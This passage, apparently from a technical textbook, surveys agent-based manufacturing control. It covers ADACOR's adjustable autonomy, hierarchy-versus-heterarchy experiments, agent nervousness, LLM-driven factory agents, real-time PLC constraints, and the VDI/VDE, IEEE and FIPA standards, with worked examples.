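Both simulations used the same agents, so these figures measure the benefit of skipping the warehouse, not the benefit of using ants over another form of control. Holvoet and Valckenaers call the results satisfactory compared with the factory's existing system, but a confidentiality agreement prevented them from publishing that system's figures.

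### How ADACOR changes its structure

PROSA lets each order holon decide when to ignore advice. ADACOR, the architecture in Leitão's thesis, treats willingness to ignore advice as a variable that rises and falls with events. Leitão and Restivo (2006), in *ADACOR*, describe its product, task and operational holons as closely related to PROSA's product, order and resource holons. Unlike PROSA's staff holon, ADACOR's supervisor holon also forms and coordinates groups, such as the machines in a cell.

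In normal operation, supervisors calculate optimised schedules at regular intervals and propose them to the holons below them. Each operational holon has an *autonomy factor*, which is low at this stage, so the holon treats the proposals as advice and usually accepts them. If it refuses one, the supervisor has to find an alternative.

When a machine fails, its holon first tries to diagnose and fix the problem itself. If it can't, it raises its autonomy factor and estimates how long the recovery will take. It then leaves a software pheromone, proportional to that estimate, with the neighbouring supervisors. The holons under those supervisors sense the pheromone, raise their own autonomy factors and pass on the signal, which weakens with each level of supervisors it crosses.

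An example with invented numbers shows how far a disturbance might spread. Suppose a machine expects a 10-minute repair and leaves a pheromone of strength 10 with the supervisor of its cell. The strength halves at each further supervisor, and a machine becomes autonomous when it senses a strength of 4 or more. The other machines in the cell sense 10 and stop following the schedule. The signal reaches the plant supervisor at strength 5 and the supervisor of the next cell at 2.5, so the machines in that cell keep following the schedule. A 3-minute repair would leave a pheromone of strength 3, which is too weak to make any other machine autonomous.

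While their autonomy is high, the operational holons deal directly with the task holons, which reallocate the work by auction. The supervisors may still send proposals, but the operational holons will probably reject them. When the estimated recovery time is over, the holons check for the pheromone and, if it is still there, remain autonomous for another period of the same length. Once the machine has recovered, its holon stops renewing the pheromone, the other holons lower their autonomy factors, and the supervisor reconciles its schedule with the work allocated in the meantime.

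If a repair estimated at 10 minutes takes 14, the holons find the pheromone still active at minute 10 and may not return to the supervisor until minute 20, six minutes after the machine is working again. Leitão and Restivo say that short estimates of the recovery time make the system more stable but are more likely to run out before the machine has recovered. A short estimate also produces a weaker signal, so fewer machines respond. Leitão and Restivo propose that the holons learn better estimates from experience.

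### Three organisations in one factory

Leitão and Restivo (2005), in *Implementation and Validation of a Holonic Manufacturing Control System*, compared hierarchy, heterarchy and ADACOR on the same software platform. They used a laboratory factory in Porto with six machine tools and one transport vehicle, and added two simulated cells so that work had alternative routes. The factory made parts for ashtrays and boxes. Each set of orders contained six parts with 17 operations, and the tests used one to four sets (6 to 24 orders).

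In the hierarchy, a supervisor scheduled the whole shop floor, while the heterarchy had no supervisor. ADACOR used the supervisor until something went wrong. Its autonomy factor could take only two values, so the experiment did not test a gradual loosening of control. In half of the scenarios, one lathe had a 25% probability of failure. Each failure destroyed the part and stopped the lathe for 60 seconds.

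The table gives the results for 18 orders. The lead times (how long a part takes to get through the factory) and the throughput come from straight lines that Leitão and Restivo fitted to their measurements. They calculated the loss of throughput separately for this number of orders.

| | Hierarchy | Heterarchy | ADACOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead time without failures | 335 | 398 | 335 |
| Lead time with failures | 353 | 410 | 327 |
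| Throughput without failures | 49.0 | 45.6 | 49.0 |
| Throughput with failures | 45.8 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Loss of throughput due to failures | 9.5% | 7.0% | 5.6% |

Without failures, ADACOR and the hierarchy gave the same result because they were organised in the same way. With failures, ADACOR did best on every measure. The heterarchy lost a smaller share of its throughput to failures than the hierarchy did, as its supporters would expect, but the hierarchy still produced slightly more with failures than the heterarchy did without them.

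According to the fitted lines, parts under ADACOR moved through the factory faster with failures than without, and the gap widens as orders increase. This looks wrong, because a failing lathe should not speed up production. Random variation between runs is therefore probably at least as large as some of the differences in the table. Leitão and Restivo call their results preliminary because they had run few experiments on an immature prototype. They tested only one kind of disturbance and do not report how much the results varied.

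### Global performance and robustness

Researchers in this field commonly describe a trade-off between optimising production and responding to change. Leitão, Karnouskos and Colombo (2022) write in *Industrial agents* that centralised and hierarchical control optimises production well but responds weakly to change. Heterarchies are supposed to respond well to change but optimise production less well.

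A hierarchy performs worse the more often its schedule goes out of date and the longer it takes to produce a new one. Suppose a new schedule takes 2 minutes. The factory works from an invalid schedule less than 1% of the time if something goes wrong every 4 hours, but 40% of the time if something goes wrong every 5 minutes. A heterarchy avoids this delay, but its limited view lowers performance even when nothing goes wrong. In the Porto experiment, this reduced throughput by about 7% at 18 orders. Faster computers and better sensors help a central scheduler, so the speed argument for heterarchy is weaker now than it was in the 1980s.

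The disagreement is also partly about the meaning of "robust". In the Porto results, a heterarchy loses a smaller percentage to failures than a hierarchy, but it doesn't produce more while failures are happening. A plant manager would usually care more about output. Robustness can also mean surviving the loss of a controller. The case for heterarchy is strong here, because when one controller fails the others still control their own machines, but the experiment never tested this by switching off the supervisor.

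Holonic designs try to avoid the trade-off by switching between the two forms of organisation. This approach is plausible, and the Porto results give it some support, but engineers have to test both modes of operation and the transitions between them.

### Agents that change plans too often

Agents that are free to react to new information can overreact. Suppose ten jobs are booked on one machine and none on an identical machine beside it. If every order agent reads the same forecast and moves its job, all ten jobs end up queued on the second machine, and at the next update they all move back. Each agent's choice is sensible given the forecast, but the forecast becomes false as soon as the other agents act on it.

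Researchers call this *nervousness*. It is especially harmful in a booking system, because scouts use the bookings to predict waiting times, and news of a change takes time to spread. *A Study of System Nervousness in Multi-agent Manufacturing Control System* (Hadeli, Valckenaers and colleagues, 2005) examined the problem in Leuven's own type of control system.

Holvoet and Valckenaers recommend that an agent change its intention only if the improvement exceeds a threshold, so that a short stoppage doesn't cause a cascade of changes. Even then, the agent should change only with a certain probability, so that a few agents move first and the others can see the effect. If each of the ten agents in the longer queue has a 20% chance of moving, the queues will on average be 8 and 2 after one update, 6.4 and 3.6 after two, and 5.1 and 4.9 after three. The threshold then keeps the agents from moving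 back and forth over the small difference that remains.

These precautions also slow the response to serious disturbances. If the first machine has broken down for the day, about half the jobs are still waiting for it after three updates. The right threshold and probability therefore depend on how long a disturbance lasts, and the agents do not have that information when it begins.

*Nervousness in dynamic self-organized holonic multi-agent systems* (2012) proposes restraining nervousness by an adjustable amount, using the type of feedback controller that keeps an oven at a set temperature. The controller calculates its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed at which the error is changing. The paper tests this approach in a simulation of a flexible manufacturing system. Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues (2015) extended ADACOR so that holons can change both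 their individual behaviour and the structure that connects them, and validated this version in two simulated cases.

### The same choice with language models

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to organise agents that use a large language model to decide what to do. The comparison used a simulated factory with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor belt. The factory places up to five wooden blocks on a plate, inspects the result and delivers it. All agents used the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4.

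The orchestrator design is a hierarchy in which one agent controls the belt and delegates tasks to an agent for each module. The peer-to-peer design is a heterarchy in which the module agents message each other and move plates along the belt themselves. The monolithic design has a single agent with access to everything, so it is not a multi-agent system. Each design attempted nine production challenges ten times.

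| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Monolithic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five single orders, including a refill and a rejected product | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Two orders at once | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All blocks in one assembly module are defective | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| An assembly module reports success but places no blocks | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
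| A section of belt reports success but does not move the plate | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All runs | 87% | 93% | 93% |

Overall, the orchestrator succeeded 78 times and each of the others 84 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The opposite results for defective blocks and the faulty belt are much harder to attribute to chance.

The solution to the defective blocks was to use the other assembly module. In its failed runs, the orchestrator kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out. Its instructions specified which module handled which type of block, which may have discouraged it from trying the other module. The solution to the faulty belt was to send the plate the other way round the hexagon. Köhle and colleagues attribute the orchestrator's success to its global view of the transport network, and the peers' failures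 to having to pass the diagnosis from agent to agent.

The orchestrator's advantage seems to have come from combining a global view with a narrow task. The monolithic agent also had a global view, but it solved the belt fault least often. Köhle and colleagues point out that the orchestrator had less to process because other agents handled assembly and inspection.

In routine work, the results resemble those from Porto. In four of the five single-order challenges, the orchestrator used the minimum possible number of machine commands in every run, while the peers sometimes used up to 70% more. Across all nine challenges, the monolithic agent averaged 163 seconds, compared with 279 for the orchestrator and 353 for the peers. Some of the peers' delay came from several agents sharing one graphics processor rather than from heterarchy itself.

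The comparison with older systems has limits. The software gave every agent a current description of the factory before each decision, whereas controllers in a classical heterarchy usually have information only about their own surroundings. Without this description, the monolithic agent's success rate fell from 93% to 88%. Köhle and colleagues acknowledge that the single central belt also put the peers at a disadvantage. The difficult challenges tested whether agents could recognise a hidden fault, while the Porto experiment measured how well agents rearranged work after a known fault.

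Köhle and colleagues suggest giving the peers a shared memory or a broadcast channel, which would bring their design closer to coordination through the environment. They did not test a mixed design like ADACOR. In such a design, the modules would follow the orchestrator until a plate had failed inspection several times, then look for another assembly module themselves.

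## Reactivity, proactivity and real-time control

In the best schedule for the two-machine factory, machine B drills job 1, machine A drills job 2, and both jobs are done after 5 minutes. Suppose A's spindle stalls at minute 2. The feed, which pushes the drill into the metal, has to stop within a fraction of a second or the drill breaks. The half-drilled workpiece then needs a new plan, but that can wait several minutes. Agent researchers would call both responses reactive, although they place very different demands on the software.

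### Three separate properties

Wooldridge expects an intelligent agent to be reactive, proactive and autonomous. But a program can respond to events in time, pursue a goal on its own initiative or run without outside control, and do any one of these without the other two:

| Program | Reactive | Proactive | Autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A routine that stops a conveyor when a pallet jams, but that a supervisor program can override at any time | Yes | No | No |
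| A planner that searches yesterday's data for ways to save tool changes and submits them for approval | No | Yes | No |
| A cleaning cycle that starts every six hours and that no other program or person can start, stop or postpone | No | No | Yes |

The cleaning cycle meets Wooldridge's definition of autonomy, which requires little. Reinpold and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an autonomous system achieves its objectives in an uncertain environment without outside intervention. The cleaning cycle does not meet this one, because it would run the same way with an empty water tank.

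In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) accept that thermostats and nuclear reactor control systems are autonomous, but do not count them as agents because they are not flexible. Wooldridge does count them as agents in his textbook chapter.

### One stalled spindle, three kinds of agent

Suppose A's agent also looks after the workpiece on its machine. What it does at minute 2 depends on how its designers built it.

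A *reactive* agent links sensor readings directly to actions, using rules that its designer wrote in advance. Suppose it has three rules: drill the loaded workpiece; if the spindle stalls, stop the feed; if the machine is out of order, send the workpiece to another machine that can drill. When the spindle stalls, the first two rules conflict. Bussmann describes a solution by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the subsumption architecture, in which each behaviour can inhibit others of lower priority. The stop rule inhibits the drilling rule, and the feed stops almost at once. The agent then follows the third rule and sends job 2 to machine B. Job 2 waits there until job 1 finishes at minute 5, then takes 12 minutes to drill and is done at minute 17.

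The agent has not considered waiting for A. If a technician gets A running again at minute 8, job 2 can restart there and finish at minute 12. The designer could add a rule to wait for short repairs, but the longest repair worth waiting for depends on B's queue and both drilling times, so the rule would have to include a calculation. Jennings and colleagues say that purely reactive agents take a short-term view because they use only local information. They add that designers have to develop such agents by trial and error, and that the interactions become too complex to understand when there are many layers of behaviour.

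A *deliberative* agent represents its goals explicitly and makes plans to reach them. The best-known type has beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). These are data structures, named after a philosophical account of how people decide what to do. Beliefs hold the agent's information about its surroundings, desires are the states it could try to bring about, and intentions are those it has committed itself to. After the stall, the agent goes through these steps:

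1. It updates its beliefs: A is down, the technician expects to finish at minute 8, and B is busy until minute 5.
2. It finds that its current intention, finishing job 2 on A at minute 4, is no longer possible.
3. It works out the options that would still get job 2 drilled. B would finish it at minute 17 and A at minute 12.
4. It adopts the intention of keeping job 2 at A and restarting it at minute 8.

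The agent keeps to this intention unless something happens that it is programmed to reconsider for, such as a longer repair estimate. Rao and Georgeff (1995) described a practical BDI interpreter and an air-traffic management system called OASIS, which was then on trial at Sydney airport. Bussmann objects that BDI agents can't act on new sensor data until it has passed through all the steps. If stopping the feed also had to wait for step 4, the drill would probably break first.

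A *hybrid* agent combines both kinds of decision-making, usually in layers. Bussmann's example is InteRRaP, which has layers for behaviour, planning and cooperation. The sensor reading first reaches the behaviour layer, where a rule stops the feed. The layer has no rule for the unfinished workpiece left on the stopped machine, so it passes the problem up to the planning layer. The planning layer can calculate that A would finish at minute 12, but the cooperation layer has to query B's agent to find out what B could offer. The decision to wait then passes back down to the behaviour layer, which carries it out.

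Other designs give every layer access to the sensors. In TouringMachines, which Jennings and colleagues describe, every layer constantly produces suggested actions, and control rules determine which layer's action the agent takes.

The hybrid agent saves the drill and finishes job 2 at minute 12, but its layers have to be coordinated. If the behaviour layer also had a rule to eject any workpiece that has stood still for three minutes, it would eject job 2's workpiece before the planning layer could restart the job. Bussmann considers this coordination the main difficulty of hybrid designs.

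### When to decide about job 2

Both jobs are finished at minute 17 if job 2 queues for B, and at minute 12 if it waits for A. The agent could also interrupt job 1 and give B to job 2 immediately. Job 1 would then restart on A at minute 8 and finish at minute 12, and job 2 would finish at minute 14. This is better than queuing for B but worse than waiting for A.

Waiting is the right choice if A is running again before minute 13, because job 2 needs 4 minutes on A. Reacting quickly by sending job 2 to B loses 5 minutes in this case, but would be correct after a serious breakdown. The agent cannot determine from the stall signal alone how serious the breakdown is.

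The agent also gains nothing by committing job 2 to B at minute 2, because B is busy until minute 5. The agent can use those three minutes to get a repair estimate. Bussmann recommends this kind of late commitment.

Delaying can help even after minute 5. Suppose the technician can only say that A will be running at either minute 8 or minute 32, with equal probability.

| Policy | If A is back at minute 8 | If A is back at minute 32 | Average |
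| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send job 2 to B at minute 5 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Wait for A, however long it takes | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Wait until minute 8, then use B if A is still down | 12 | 20 | 16 |

The third policy has the best average, but only an agent that keeps watching and is willing to revise its plan can follow it.

Thinking for too long is also harmful. Jennings and colleagues describe planning programs that are guaranteed to find the action that was best when they began calculating, but may find it too late to be useful. If A is out of order for the rest of the day, job 2 should go to B at minute 5 and finish at minute 17. An agent that only decides this at minute 11 will finish the job at minute 23.

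### Fast responses and guaranteed ones

Wooldridge's definition of reactivity requires a response "in a timely fashion" but does not specify a time limit. Reinpold and colleagues therefore list real-time capability separately, as the ability to react within tight time limits that the physical system sets.

Engineers also distinguish between soft real time, where a late response is worth less than a prompt one, and hard real time, where a late response counts as a failure. Stopping the feed has a hard deadline, while the new plan for job 2 has a soft one, because each minute of delay after minute 5 adds at most a minute to production.

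For a hard deadline, the longest response time matters more than the average. Suppose a drill breaks 50 milliseconds after its spindle stalls. One program usually stops the feed within 5 milliseconds, but once in a thousand stalls it takes 200 because its computer is busy with another task. A second program always takes between 10 and 20 milliseconds. The second program is slower on average, but it prevents the one broken drill per thousand stalls that the first allows.

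PLCs are built for the second kind of performance. At the start of each pass through its program, called a scan cycle, a PLC copies its inputs. The program works from that copy, and the outputs change only at the end of the pass. Suppose a pass takes 10 milliseconds. If the spindle stalls just before the PLC copies its inputs, the command to stop the feed goes out at the end of that pass, about 10 milliseconds later. If it stalls just after, the PLC doesn't register the stall until the next pass, and the command goes out after about 20 milliseconds. Sensors and output circuits add a little more delay. A signal that lasts only 4 milliseconds can fall between two readings and go unnoticed.

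Engineers can therefore calculate the worst case before the plant runs if they know the longest time the program can take. Many PLCs also have a watchdog, a timer that puts the controller into a fault state if a pass takes too long.

An agent's calculations are hard to fit into this cycle because the time they take varies with the problem. If checking one assignment of operations to machines takes 10 microseconds, checking all 1,024 assignments for ten operations with two possible machines each takes about 10 milliseconds and doubles the length of the pass. With twenty operations, the same search takes more than 10 seconds, during which the PLC would not react to a stalled spindle. A programmer can avoid this by checking only 100 assignments per pass, which adds 1 millisecond to each pass, or by running the search as a low-priority task that the machine control can interrupt.

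### Where agents run

The usual solution is to run the agent on another computer and have the PLC control the machine. Bussmann's design method assumes this arrangement, so existing control technology handles most of the real-time problems.

Leitão, Karnouskos and colleagues found the same preference in *Common Practices for Integrating Industrial Agents and Low Level Automation Functions*, which collected 17 examples of connections between agents and control devices in factories, power systems and buildings. In ten, the agent ran only on a separate computer; in five, it ran on the device itself; and two allowed either arrangement. They concluded that agents usually do not perform hard real-time control. Putting an agent inside the controller brings little benefit when the events relevant to the agent unfold over seconds or minutes.

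The examples came mainly from members of a working group, so they reflect research more than everyday industrial use. Most of the eight factory examples had only reached laboratory validation.

The exceptions vary in how much of the machine the agent controls. In what Leitão and colleagues call weak embedding, the agent shares the device with an ordinary control program, which still guarantees the response time. One of their examples is a Java agent that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small inexpensive computer, and controls robotic cells. In strong embedding, the agent runs the control logic itself. Only two of the 17 examples allowed this, and one of them used JamaicaVM, a Java runtime designed for real-time programs.

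Agents can also consist of ordinary PLC code, like Vogel-Heuser's agents that compensate for failed sensors. DaimlerChrysler's shifting-table agents also ran on PLCs. Such tasks suit a PLC when they need only a fixed amount of arithmetic, because the programmer can then limit how long each pass through the code takes.

### IEC 61131-3 and IEC 61499

Two international standards describe how to program industrial controllers. IEC 61131-3 defines the usual PLC languages, among them one that looks like a wiring diagram and one that resembles Pascal. IEC 61499 builds programs from function blocks, which are units of code with separate inputs for events and for data. The differences that matter most for agents are these:

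| | IEC 61131-3 | IEC 61499 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When code runs | Usually on every pass or at a fixed interval | When an event reaches its block |
| How a message takes effect | The program checks for new messages on its next pass | The message triggers an event that starts the block |
| Programs for several controllers | Engineers usually write one for each and program the communication between them | Engineers draw one network of blocks and distribute it over the controllers |
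| Changes during operation | Depend on the manufacturer's tools | The standard includes commands to create, connect and delete blocks |

IEC 61499 is closer than IEC 61131-3 to the way agents work. A call for proposals can trigger the function block that calculates a bid, and the block uses no computing time when there is nothing to bid for. In an IEC 61131-3 program, the agent has to check for a call in every scan cycle.

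However, running code in response to events does not guarantee a response time. Suppose each event takes 2 milliseconds to process and ten others are waiting when the spindle stalls. If the controller handles events in order of arrival, it starts processing the stall only after 20 milliseconds. To guarantee a maximum response time, engineers have to know how many events can arrive at once, or give the urgent ones priority.

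Existing plants also influence the choice. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Industrial Agents* (2020) describes low-level control systems as mainly PLCs running IEC 61131-3 programs, and most companies will want to add agents to the controllers they already have.

### Choosing an interface with IEEE 2660.1

An agent on a separate computer needs a way to read the PLC's data and send it commands. Manufacturers provide different, often proprietary, ways to do this, so a connection written for one machine may be useless for another. IEEE 2660.1-2020 calls this the interface problem and gives engineers a method for choosing an interface rather than prescribing a single one.

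In *Integration Patterns for Interfacing Software Agents with Industrial Automation Systems*, Leitão, Karnouskos and colleagues derived four templates from existing practice. The method builds on these templates, which differ in where the agent runs and whether it communicates directly with the controller.

| | Agent on another computer ("hybrid") | Agent on the control device ("on-device") |
| --- | --- | --- |
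| Direct requests and replies ("tightly coupled") | Gives the agent direct access, but slows down when the network is busy | Avoids network delays, but both programs share one processor |
| Messages through a broker ("loosely coupled") | Scales well to many agents and devices, but the broker adds to the network delay | Can make it easier to add agents to an existing device, but puts an extra step between two programs in the same box |

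A tightly coupled agent on the device usually works through the manufacturer's software library. Leitão and colleagues say this generally limits it to soft real time, or to hard deadlines on a longer time scale. Compiling the agent into the controller's own software can give hard real-time guarantees, but they found the tools for developing such agents lacking.

*Alignment of the IEEE Industrial Agents Recommended Practice Standard* (Leitão, Karnouskos and colleagues, 2023) explains how an engineer gets from these templates to a specific product. Experts rate existing interfaces on a five-level scale for response time, scalability and reusability, and a database stores the averages. The engineer enters the agent's purpose, the type of industry, any technical constraints and a weight for each criterion. The method discards interfaces that do not meet the constraints and ranks the rest by weighted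 score.

The weights can decide which interface scores higher. Suppose an interface on the device scores 5 for response time and 2 for reusability, and one over the network scores 3 and 5. With equal weights, the network interface scores higher, by 4.0 to 3.5. If response time counts for 80%, the interface on the device scores higher, by 4.4 to 3.4. The two tie when response time counts for 60%.

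In the article's main example, a company wants to connect an industrial robot to an agent at two stages of the robot's life. While the robot is still being manufactured, the agent only monitors it. The robot cannot host agents at this stage, and response time and reusability count equally. The method recommends running the agent on another computer and connecting it directly to the robot through OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data. Later, the robot welds parts on a production line, and the agent starts and stops its programs. The robot's controller can now host an agent, and response time counts for 80%, so the method recommends running the agent on the controller.

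The example shows how the method works but not which change mattered, because the weights, the agent's task and the robot's ability to host agents all changed together. A second example, the switching of street lights, is more informative because only the switches' ability to host agents changes, while the weights stay the same, with 60% for scalability. In both cases the recommendation is a remote agent that communicates through a broker.

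Leitão and colleagues point out that the method's results depend on the experts' ratings, that the data in the standard are only indicative, and that the criteria leave out the amount and frequency of data. This omission matters in their example of monitoring a machine tool's spindle, where the method recommends a remote agent for the sensor data. They advise putting the agent on a device near the machine instead if it has to take 1,000 or more readings a second.

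A weighted average is also unsuitable for a hard deadline. With equal weights, a good score for reusability can offset a poor one for response time, but a late response can still damage a drill. Engineers therefore have to treat the deadline as a constraint and measure the worst-case response time themselves, because they cannot derive a figure in milliseconds from an expert's rating.

### How much autonomy a factory needs

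Reinpold and colleagues found that the more demanding capabilities they associate with autonomy were rare in published agent applications. They suggest that a high degree of autonomy is often neither desirable nor necessary in production. Many agents only route orders and workpieces, for which simple rules based on the machines' current state are enough. They say more autonomy is necessary when an agent meets completely unknown situations, when people cannot intervene in time, or when its surroundings seriously threaten it.

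DaimlerChrysler's auctions support this view. The workpiece agents followed a simple rule, made no long-term plans and did not learn, yet the simulated line came close to its theoretical maximum. Simple rules are also easier to test, and a manager responsible for a plant's safety has good reason to prefer software whose possible actions can be listed on one page.

But a capability's rarity in published applications is weak evidence that factories don't need it. The capability may be too difficult or expensive to build, or researchers may have left it out of a demonstration. Reinpold and colleagues note that an agent may also have capabilities that the published report doesn't mention.

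Cases in which people cannot intervene in time may also be more common than the exception suggests. If machine A stalls at two in the morning and the planner arrives at six, an agent that needs permission to move job 2 could lose four hours, even though the situation is neither unknown nor dangerous. Bussmann also argues that local controllers need to pursue goals as well as react, because otherwise they may adapt to every disturbance and still not achieve what the factory needs.

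Dividing "high autonomy" into its parts resolves much of the disagreement. In Reinpold and colleagues' scheme, the most demanding capabilities are proactivity, flexibility (having several ways to reach a goal and deliberating about which goals to pursue), adaptability (changing one's own structure or behaviour), and robustness. Factories want robustness because every stoppage costs money. Comparing two ways of finishing job 2 is useful and carries little risk. Their claim is convincing for software that revises its own goals or rewrites its own behaviour, which is much harder to approve.

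A company can therefore grant these freedoms separately, using what the VDI/VDE guideline calls a "scope of action". It might let A's agent hold a workpiece for up to 11 minutes or send it to B without approval, but give the agent no access to the routine that stops the feed.

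## Standards for agents in automation

Suppose the owner of the two-machine factory buys the machine agents from one company and the job agents from another. Before machine A can bid for job 2, the two companies have to agree on several things that a single developer could decide alone.

| What they have to agree on | Example from the factory | Document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | What does the contract mean by "agent"? | VDI/VDE 2653, Part 1 |
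| Messages and their meaning | Is "8 minutes" an estimate or a binding offer? | FIPA specifications, VDI/VDE 2193 |
| Platform services | How does job 2's agent find the machines that can drill? | FIPA specifications |
| Design patterns | Which agent stores the drilling times? | VDI/VDE 2653, Part 4 |
| Description of the machine | Where can other software look up the largest hole A can drill? | Asset Administration Shell |

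Other standards deal with the machine's controller. IEEE 2660.1 helps engineers connect an agent to the controller, and IEC 61131-3 and IEC 61499 describe how to program the controller.

### Which documents bind

No law requires engineers to follow these documents, but an owner can make one binding by writing it into a purchase contract. The fundamentals part of VDI/VDE 2653, *Multi-agent systems in industrial automation* (2018), describes VDI/VDE guidelines as decision aids. Volunteers from universities and industry write the guidelines in German and English, and the German text is authoritative.

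FIPA's wording is stricter, although its members do not have to use its specifications either. In its library of message types, FIPA (2002) requires agents to follow the definition of any type they use. But the only type that every compliant agent has to support is "not understood". Read literally, this requirement allows a compliant agent to answer every call for proposals with "not understood". A buyer who wants agents that can bid should therefore list the necessary message types and protocols in the contract, rather than ask only for FIPA compliance.

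### The four parts of VDI/VDE 2653

| Part | Edition | Contents | Use to an engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Fundamentals | May 2018, first published June 2010 | Terms, properties of agent systems, selected applications | Deciding whether agents suit a project, and writing a specification that others will understand |
| 2, Development | February 2018, replacing January 2012 | Criteria for comparing development methods and agent platforms | Choosing a method and a platform |
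| 3, Application | In the series by 2018 | Field reports from companies and universities | Learning from earlier projects |
| 4, Patterns | February 2022 | Designs for field-level control and energy systems | Starting from a design that others have already used |

The catalogue entry for VDI's *Multi-agent systems in industrial automation* (2018) lists this edition of Part 1 as active and the most current. Its examples cover power grids, logistics, data analysis and buildings as well as factories. Each field report in Part 3 describes the original problem, the agent-based solution, its benefits and what the developers learned.

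For Part 2, VDI/VDE (2018) drew up separate lists of criteria for methods and platforms. The platform criteria include how thoroughly others have tested the software, who maintains it, how well it works with other systems and which standards it follows. These criteria can favour different products. For example, a platform that has been tested through twenty years of use may no longer have developers to maintain it.

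Part 4 covers design patterns, proven solutions to recurring problems, described so that other engineers can reuse them. VDI/VDE's *Multi-agent systems in industrial automation* (2022) examines more than twenty existing agent systems for such patterns. It classifies agents by how quickly they have to respond, how closely they are integrated with the machine, and how they make decisions, from simple reflexes to learning. It recommends fixed rules for time-critical controllers and reserves more complex methods for tasks such as scheduling. It does not claim to cover every purpose, and refers readers to working groups at IEEE and at IFAC, the international federation for automatic control.

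### A resource agent at work

*Software Agents with Design Patterns for Industrial Automation Control* (Cruz Salazar, 2024) describes the four main patterns. Cruz Salazar's doctoral research at the Technical University of Munich contributed to Part 4.

| Pattern | Task | ISA-95 levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource agent | Represents a machine and gives access to it | 0 to 2 |
| Process agent | Supervises a production recipe and coordinates its steps | 2 to 3 |
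| Communication agent | Translates between manufacturers' own interfaces and common protocols | 1 to 3 |
| Agent management system | Matches agents' names to their network addresses | 1 to 2 |

The resource agent contains a control module and a diagnosis module, which belong to its knowledge base. Suppose job 1 needs a 6-millimetre hole and machine B has to drill it. The patterns could divide the work like this:

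1. The process agent finds the hole in job 1's recipe and gets the address of B's resource agent from the management system.
2. It sends that agent a request to drill the hole.
3. The resource agent checks its knowledge base to see whether B can drill 6-millimetre holes and has the right bit.
4. The control module starts the drilling routine on B's PLC. If the PLC accepts only its manufacturer's protocol, a communication agent translates the command.
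5. The diagnosis module compares the motor current with its normal value. If the current is too high, the resource agent warns the process agent that the bit may be blunt, and the process agent can send the next job to A.
6. The resource agent reports that the hole is finished.

If the factory later replaces B's PLC, engineers have to change the resource agent's control module and perhaps the translation, but the recipe stays the same. PROSA's resource holons keep changes local in a similar way.

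The pattern does not specify how the resource agent should calculate a bid or how long it may take to report a fault, so two companies can both follow it and still deliver agents that cannot work together.

### FIPA's rise and standstill

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) originated outside industrial production. At its first meeting, held at Imperial College London in April 1996, participants planned to complete a first set of specifications by the end of 1997 (FIPA, 1997). Its first president was Leonardo Chiariglione, known for his leading role in the MPEG group, which sets standards for digital video. According to *The First Twenty Years of Agent-Based Software Development with JADE* (Bergenti, Caire and colleagues, 2020), he and his colleagues expected agents to help provide multimedia services. In the specifications' examples, agents sell plums, reserve tickets and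 stream films.

FIPA had 56 members in June 2002. That December, it gave its main message specifications the status of "Standard", which, according to FIPA's *Standard Status*, requires successful implementations on more than one agent platform.

In March 2005 FIPA's members voted unanimously to join the IEEE Computer Society, hoping to bring agent standards into mainstream software development. The society accepted FIPA as its eleventh standards committee on 8 June. But joining did not turn FIPA's specifications into IEEE standards, and Huget (2012), writing on FIPA's behalf, was still looking for members to help with the "significant effort" of converting them. The committee had approved a new standard of its own in January 2012, a template for documenting design processes.

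A copy of FIPA's home page with a 2022 copyright notice describes the organisation as "currently not active". Its specifications remain open to everyone, so engineers can still build on them in 2026, but FIPA is unlikely to correct mistakes or add message types.

### A message from machine A to job 2

After job 1 has gone to machine A, job 2's agent calls for proposals. A can finish job 2 at minute 8, so its agent sends this message:

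```
(propose
  :sender (agent-identifier :name machine-A)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name job-2))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name machine-A)
        (drill job-2))
      (= (any ?t (= (finish-minute job-2) ?t)) 8))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology drilling-shop
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id job-2-17
  :in-reply-to call-17
  :reply-by 20260302T080030000Z)
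```

The content consists of the action that A offers to perform and the condition that it will finish at minute 8. FIPA's message structure specification (2002) defines 13 fields, and this message uses ten of them.

| Group | Fields | In this message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of message | performative | A proposal |
| Participants | sender, receiver, reply-to | From machine A to job 2 |
| Content | content | Drill job 2, finishing at minute 8 |
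| Description of the content | language, encoding, ontology | FIPA's own content language, with terms from a list called "drilling-shop" |
| Control of the conversation | protocol, conversation-id, reply-with, in-reply-to, reply-by | Part of a contract net, in reply to call 17, with an answer due by 08:00:30 |

Only the performative field is compulsory. Agents can leave out other fields when the context makes them obvious, but FIPA does not guarantee that such agents can communicate with others. Developers can add their own fields if the names begin with "X-".

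Every conversation needs a unique identifier, because a job agent may be negotiating with several machines at once. FIPA suggests combining the agent's name with a running number.

The sender measures the reply deadline by its own clock. If A's clock runs one minute fast, an acceptance that job 2's agent sends at 08:00:10 arrives at 08:01:10 by A's clock, 40 seconds after the deadline. Agents that use short deadlines therefore need synchronised clocks.

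The ontology field names the list of terms that gives the content its meaning, but the companies have to write the list themselves. If A's developers measure time in minutes and the job agent's developers use seconds, the agents can exchange correctly formed messages and still misinterpret every bid.

### What a proposal means

FIPA's message types are based on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle's idea of speech acts, which are things people do by speaking. For example, someone who says "I promise" is making a promise rather than describing one. FIPA's library defines 22 such acts for agents.

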